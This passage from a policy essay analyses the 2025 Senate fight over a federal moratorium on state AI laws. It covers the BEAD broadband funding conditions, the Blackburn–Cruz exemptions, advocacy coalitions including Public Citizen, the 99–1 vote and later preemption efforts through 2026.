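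Later in June, Cruz revised the Senate Commerce Committee's text so that the ban applied only to a state to which BEAD money was "obligated on or after the date of enactment". Obligating a grant means legally committing the money, which happens before it is paid out. The Commerce Department had already obligated the program's original $42.45 billion, so Cruz's office told Broadband Breakfast that the condition applied "only to the unobligated $500M" and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this. Insurance Journal (2025) also described the revision as a limit on who could use a new $500 million fund.

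Public Citizen disagreed, warning in *Cruz AI Moratorium Is a Decade-Long Gift to Big Tech* that the Commerce Department could "withhold or claw back all existing BEAD funding" from states that refused to give up their right to regulate AI.

In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) agreed with Cruz that the main spending condition, subsection (p), covered only the new $500 million and any later appropriations. But the bill also changed the program's deobligation rule, subsection (g), to let the department take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that was not complying with the moratorium. The new rule set no limit on when the department had awarded the funds or which appropriation they came from.

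A state that accepted any part of the $500 million would have become subject to the moratorium. If it then enforced an AI law, even by mistake, the department could have taken back its entire BEAD grant, including the part that predated the bill. If Utah had accepted an even share of the new money, around $10 million, and then enforced its chatbot disclosure law, it would have risked losing both that money and its original $317 million grant.

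Refusing the new money would have reduced a state's risk but not eliminated it. The department could also deobligate grants for poor performance or wasteful spending. If it took back a state's old grant on those grounds and then awarded the money again, the second award would come after the bill became law, so the state would have to comply with the moratorium to receive it. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation made the same point in Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025). Bullock and Arnold thought a court would most likely read the deobligation rule as they did, but conceded that this was "not 100% certain".

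Cantwell went further in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, arguing that even a state that refused the new money would lose access to its old grant. States had not yet committed their broadband money to the companies that would build the networks, and the revised text barred anyone from obligating money for those companies' spending unless the state complied with the moratorium. The Center for American Progress made a similar argument in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) and added that every state would have to certify its compliance in its regular BEAD reports.

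This argument is weaker than Bullock and Arnold's. The revised ban did not apply to a state that had received no BEAD money since the bill became law, so such a state could truthfully certify that it was complying. The Center for American Progress acknowledged this but worried that the department might reject the certification anyway, leaving the state to sue while its money was frozen.

That worry had some basis. The department had not yet approved the states' final spending plans, and the Center for American Progress noted that the department had recently revoked three approvals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also written that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", but an optional $500 million program could do that only if every state joined. On June 30 Cantwell said Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's plan unless it included the new money.

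Cruz's office rejected this, but its own account had changed. Neenan (2025), in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, reported that the office said a state could lose existing BEAD funds only if it took the extra money. The office thereby conceded Bullock and Arnold's main point, because any state that joined the program would put its existing funds at risk.

It is less clear whether the original BEAD money was still at risk by the time of the vote. The Center for American Progress wrote on July 1 that the text released on June 27 had fixed nearly every problem the center had found with that money. But Neenan, Arnold and Bullock all thought on June 30 that the department could still take back older grants.

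Public Citizen was therefore right that the department could have reached nearly all of the $42.45 billion, at least under the text that Cruz described as optional. States had already spent a little of it on things like administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). Cruz was wrong to claim that only the $500 million was at stake. But Public Citizen misdescribed which states were most at risk. The clearest danger was to states that took the new money and kept enforcing their AI laws, not to states that turned it down. Branch's fact sheet also stated that states "must forfeit" their broadband funding if they kept their laws, but the department would have been allowed, not required, to take back old grants.

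### The Blackburn–Cruz exemptions

Blackburn wanted to protect the ELVIS Act and state laws against child sexual abuse material. The June 29 compromise mentioned both subjects in its examples of generally applicable laws that states could keep enforcing, which included laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

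However, the sentence ended with a condition, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* quotes in full. An exempt law had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" and in order to "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purpose" of that law. In Public Citizen's statement the next day, Branch argued that this condition made the exemptions "meaningless" and undermined "every consumer protection law passed at the state level".

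If Tennessee took action under the ELVIS Act against a company selling cloned voices of country singers, the company would argue that the Act's AI provisions are disproportionate because nearly all of their burden falls on AI companies. In *The AI Moratorium*, a follow-up published on the night of June 29, Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought this argument would probably succeed.

Tennessee might have answered that the condition applied only to the last item on the list, "a body of common law", and not to laws on voice and likeness. Arnold and Bullock rejected this partly because a comma separated the condition from the list, but Cantwell's release prints the clause without that comma. Their better reason is that common law is general by nature and so is unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, which means the condition would have had almost no effect if it applied to common law alone.

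Haykel had identified the state's stronger answer, which was that a court could look at the whole right-of-publicity statute. Because the statute also restricts people who exploit a singer's identity without AI, the burden on AI companies would then seem less disproportionate. Tennessee could also have argued that the burden was not "undue", because nobody can protect singers from voice cloning without restricting the companies that do it. But the text's wording was "undue or disproportionate", so a court could have accepted that argument and still found the burden disproportionate.

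Thierer read the compromise in nearly the opposite way. He argued that the moratorium already exempted generally applicable laws and that the new wording merely named some of them. He expected states to stretch the exemption by writing rules that regulated AI "without calling it such". States would have had a reason to try, but he did not explain how a law written specifically for AI could avoid burdening AI disproportionately, which was the main objection. He also acknowledged many unanswered questions about how to enforce the moratorium.

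The condition also created some doubt about broader laws. Arnold and Bullock thought it made rules on facial recognition and data protection less likely to qualify, and the privacy group EPIC (2025) raised a similar objection about laws that protect people from AI harms. Cantwell expected social media companies to use the condition against lawsuits over addictive feeds, including one that dozens of state attorneys general had brought against Meta. Her warning about robocalls, which Arkansas has restricted since 1981, is less convincing. She counted automatic dialers as AI because they can dial without a human, but the bill's definition required a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions.

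Ordinary consumer protection law was in less danger than Branch claimed. A ban on deceptive sales practices burdens a company no more when a chatbot misleads customers than when a salesperson does. The committee also made such laws safer in late June by putting an "or" between the exemption for laws that ease AI adoption and the exemption for generally applicable laws. Even on the most literal reading, a state fraud law then no longer had to ease AI adoption to qualify.

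The exemptions were therefore not "meaningless" in general, and the claim about "every consumer protection law" was far from true. Branch was probably right about laws aimed specifically at AI, including the ELVIS Act, which Blackburn had negotiated the compromise to save.

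## The coalition and the Senate's 99–1 vote

Public Citizen worked with other groups against the moratorium, signing three joint letters to Congress and helping to run a petition. It also cited opposition from governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers, who wrote to Congress separately. Their separate opposition matters when judging the group's influence, because many of these officials were Republicans and the moratorium's fate depended on a handful of Republican senators.

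### The letters and the petition

Demand Progress, a nonprofit that works on technology policy, organized the first letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). It went to the House on May 19, three days before the House passed the bill. About 140 organizations signed it, among them labor unions, Greenpeace, Mozilla and an association of school superintendents. They asked the House to reject the moratorium outright, calling it a "total immunity provision" under which even a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm would be accountable to nobody.

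That was an exaggeration, for the same reason that Public Citizen's talk of a legal vacuum was. But the signers also made a better argument, that without rules requiring companies to disclose how their AI works, state regulators might learn too little to enforce even the negligence and discrimination laws that the moratorium exempted. A tenant turned down by a scoring program can hardly bring a discrimination case without knowing that the program exists.

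Public Citizen next signed a letter to senators from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organizations. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* reported the letter on June 12. In The Leadership Conference's *Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate Opposing Ban*, the groups asked the Senate to remove the moratorium "no matter how it appears", arguing that no edit could fix it. They were mainly concerned about discrimination. Colorado, Washington and Virginia require independent testing or accuracy standards for facial recognition, and the signers feared that without such laws, police would use untested systems and arrest the wrong people.

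The signers wrote about those laws more carefully than Public Citizen had in its own list of 200, saying that a "broad reading" of the bill "could" block enforcement. But they also claimed that the term "automated decision system" covered any computerized system, which went beyond the bill's definition.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, announced on June 17 in *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) that more than 60,000 people had signed the petition asking the Senate to strike the moratorium. It named Public Citizen as a coordinator of the petition, alongside itself, Consumer Reports, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Accountable Tech. Beller called the moratorium "a blank check for AI misuse".

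Common Sense Media also cited a poll it ran with the firm Echelon Insights, in which more than four in five voters took the opponents' side. To do so, they had to agree that AI is exciting but risky and that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Few people would disagree with that statement, so the result is poor evidence of what voters thought about preemption.

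Demand Progress sent its second letter, under the same title, to the Senate on June 25. The text and signers, including Public Citizen, were nearly the same as in May. The main additions were a complaint that tying the moratorium to broadband grants was "budgetary blackmail" and a statement that "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable". By signing, Public Citizen committed itself to refusing a softer version four days before Cruz and Blackburn offered one.

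Public Citizen did not, however, sign the last big letter, which a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) sent to Senate leaders on June 30 to oppose the Blackburn–Cruz compromise. Common Sense Media, Encode AI, the Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation led the effort. This coalition reached further to the right than the earlier ones and included the Center for Arizona Policy, the Institute for Family Studies and many groups that fight child trafficking and sexual exploitation.

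Its signers objected, as Public Citizen did in a separate statement that day, that the "undue or disproportionate burden" condition would undo the exemptions. They added that the compromise would fail in its own aim of ending the patchwork of state laws, because states with AI laws and healthy budgets would turn down their share of $500 million.

### The state officials

Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget*, published on the day of the vote, listed 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers, conservative governors, faith leaders and "more than 130 advocacy groups" among the moratorium's opponents. The last figure probably refers to the June 30 letter, which Public Citizen had not signed. The group had endorsed the state lawmakers' letter when it came out, and Beller called the moratorium "a slap in the face" to legislators of both parties who had passed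 AI laws.

The governors were the hardest for Senate Republicans to ignore because they wanted the budget bill to pass, whereas a senator could dismiss Greenpeace as an opponent of the whole bill. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been President Trump's press secretary, led a letter that 16 other Republican governors signed. Woolf quotes its central passage in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. The governors supported the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", but wrote that they "cannot support a provision that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens".

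In the House, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she had not known about the moratorium when she voted for the bill and would have voted no if she had. Obsolete reported that the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, also opposed it. The House had passed its version by a single vote and would have to vote again on the Senate's, so Republican leaders risked the entire package by keeping the moratorium.

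### From the compromise to the vote

Blackburn had been working against the moratorium for weeks. On June 18 she joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee for an online discussion of its dangers. A week later she wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune opposing it, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri signed her letter, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn made her deal with Cruz, partly because she thought it would help her get the Kids Online Safety Act through his committee, according to a Politico report cited in *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an article in the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer.

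The deal lasted about a day. Arnold and Bullock published their analysis that night, arguing that the text would probably not protect the ELVIS Act, and on Monday several advocacy groups took the analysis to the Senate leadership. The podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis were reportedly calling Blackburn's office. On Bannon's show, Davis had urged listeners to call their senators about what he called "AI amnesty". He also said he had texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral.

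Cantwell and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts filed their own amendment to strike the clause that Monday. To support it, Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee staff compiled more than twenty criticisms of the compromise in *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Public Citizen called the new text "a clever Trojan horse" in a statement that appeared directly before a quotation from Bannon and Davis about a "semi-truck sized" loophole.

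Blackburn withdrew on Monday night. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a national privacy law (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She joined Cantwell in offering amendment 2814, whose operative text was "Strike section 40012." That section also contained the extra $500 million for BEAD, so the amendment removed the money along with the moratorium.

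The Senate reached the amendment after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, during an all-night session of votes on the budget bill. The Congressional Record (2025) lists the exchange under June 30, the day the session began. Cruz called up the compromise, blamed "outside interests" for its collapse and withdrew it. He said many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and proposed adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted.

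Blackburn thanked Cruz for trying, then argued that Congress had shown it could not legislate on emerging technology, whereas the states had done so. She asked for a recorded vote. Ninety-nine senators, including Cruz, voted to strike the moratorium (vote 363). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

### How many senators really opposed it

Republicans held 53 Senate seats and the Democratic caucus held 47, counting two independents. An amendment needs a simple majority. It fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it, which J.D. Vance had little reason to do, since the administration supported the moratorium. If the whole Democratic caucus voted to strike the moratorium, opponents still needed four Republican votes. Several other Democratic proposals lost 47–53 that night, which showed that the caucus could vote as a bloc.

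The Texas Tribune had named four Republicans as the moratorium's most ardent opponents: Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. With all four, the amendment would pass 51–49. Without Blackburn, the vote would be tied and the moratorium would stay in the bill. This helps explain why Cruz negotiated with her in particular, and why so many people spent Monday trying to change her mind.

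She may not have been quite so indispensable. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reported that Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment to strike, and Congressional Record entries also list Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a co-sponsor. Either could have supplied the fourth vote, although co-sponsoring an amendment that was about to win doesn't necessarily mean they would have defied the party to pass it. Cruz told the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily", but on these numbers the vote would have been close.

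Once Cruz had given up on the moratorium, Republicans who voted to keep it would have angered their governors and gained nothing, so the 99–1 vote is a poor measure of how many senators disliked it. A better guess is the low fifties.

The essay *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which had supported the moratorium. He described the vote as an effort by Republican leaders to reunite their members before the final vote on the budget bill. He wrote that they had wanted a unanimous result to signal that the tally did not reflect the real count. He called the outcome "a really close win" for the opponents.

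Chilson had an interest in making the defeat look narrow, and some details of his account are wrong or doubtful. He thought Cruz had moved the amendment, but Blackburn did. A plan for a unanimous recorded vote is also hard to reconcile with Cruz's request for a voice vote. The main point doesn't depend on Chilson's account, though, because Cruz voted against the moratorium despite having sponsored it.

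Tillis's vote is no better a measure of support. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, point out that Tillis opposed the whole budget bill, and Chilson wrote that he had hardly been involved in the dispute. The essay that quotes Chilson attributes the vote to a principled refusal to support any amendment. Tillis did complain earlier in the session about "gimmicks" meant to produce a "show vote", but he was referring to a Democratic motion on taxes.

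### Why the moratorium lost

Cruz said on the Senate floor that the deal's enemies had been "Communist China", Governor Gavin Newsom of California and other Democratic politicians, the head of a teachers' union, "transgender groups" and the radical left. Brown and O'Brien pointed out that the list omitted the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had also opposed the moratorium. Cruz offered no evidence that anyone on the list had influenced Blackburn, and most of them were unlikely to have done so.

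The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) credits conservatives instead. Governors, state lawmakers, the Heritage Foundation and activists such as Davis wore down support within the party while the bill was in the Senate. Thierer, who had first proposed a moratorium the year before, agreed that Republican "animus surrounding Big Tech" had made the difference. This explanation is more likely because the Democrats' votes were never in doubt, so the people Republican senators listened to mattered most.

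But Blackburn's concern for musicians and children, rather than general hostility to technology companies, explains why she agreed to a five-year moratorium on Sunday and rejected it on Monday. She accepted it when she believed it would spare laws protecting those groups and turned against it after lawyers argued that it would not. Transformer concludes that the result was a victory for critics of the technology industry rather than for people worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and that a moratorium limited to laws about extreme risks would have passed. The claim about a narrower moratorium is a guess, but it fits how readily Blackburn compromised on everything else.

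The legal analysis and the calls from Bannon and Davis reached Senator Blackburn's office on the same day, so outsiders can't tell which influenced her more. Her floor speech is consistent with both having influenced her. She spoke of entertainers and children, but also of governors, attorneys general and House members who had "expressed concern".

Axios put more weight on the broadband money. *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (Axios, 2025) says Cruz's decision to tie the moratorium to grants in order to satisfy the Byrd rule "backfired", because advocacy groups could then warn that states stood to lose $42 billion. *Senate strips AI moratorium* (Axios, 2025) reports that some Republicans objected to putting popular internet grants at risk. The tie to grants probably widened the opposition, and it led the parliamentarian to look at the clause again. It is a less convincing explanation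 of the final night, because Blackburn had accepted the compromise even though it left the dispute over older grants unresolved, and she did not mention broadband when she gave her reasons for backing out.

Most accounts give advocacy groups some of the credit. Transformer names Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI, and says Blackburn might not have changed her mind without them. The case for the institute is fairly specific, since it published the analysis that other groups took to the Senate within a day. The groups had to convince only Blackburn, not a majority of senators, that the text did not do what she thought it did.

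### Public Citizen's share

Public Citizen's July 1 statement called the vote a "resounding defeat" for technology lobbyists and credited consumer advocates, civil rights groups, state lawmakers and parents. Branch said the vote showed that Americans were aware of AI's harms "in real time", but it can't show that, because the moratorium's supporters voted with its opponents. Branch then asked Congress to turn to a federal floor and to "fighting the rest of this big ugly budget bill", which set the group apart from the Republican governors whose opposition to the moratorium it had just praised.

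The clearest sign that anyone in the Senate used Public Citizen's work comes from Cantwell's staff, who quoted the group in the June 30 collection and in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, where it appears last. In the second, Public Citizen said that the broadband version forced states into an "impossible choice" between protecting residents and providing internet access. The committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell's announcement of the result, describes an "impossible choice" between enforcing consumer protections and accepting the grants. Her staff may have taken the phrase from Public Citizen, but it is common, and Markey's office used it too.

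Cantwell was already leading the opposition when she quoted Public Citizen, so the group gave her material for an argument she was going to make anyway. There is no comparable evidence that it influenced Blackburn or any other Republican. The accounts by Axios, the Associated Press and Transformer mention several other organizations but not Public Citizen. The articles are short, so the omission doesn't prove that the group had no effect.

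Public Citizen's list of 200 laws reached a wider audience, but Bloomberg Law cited it only after the Senate had voted. Before the vote, the group probably contributed most through its organizing, such as the petition and its part in making the opposition look broad. It is hard to trace a particular senator's vote to that work, and more than a hundred other groups were also doing it.

### What the vote did not settle

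The House passed the Senate's version of the bill on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day. In *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*, Kohler (2025) expected a second attempt in Congress to need another reconciliation bill or a deal with Democrats, and warned that the administration might act against state laws without Congress.

In late 2025, Republicans tried and failed to attach preemption to the defense bill. Public Citizen published *Robo-Trump* during that effort. In December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some of the states' remaining broadband money, which Cruz had also used as leverage. In March 2026, the White House released a framework in which it asked Congress to override state AI laws.

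The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, which Public Citizen also opposed, would limit preemption to three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

The dispute was still open at the end of 2026. EPIC had signed both Demand Progress letters, and in late November Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the group had contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to persist after the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections, but thought the new Congress could produce a federal standard.
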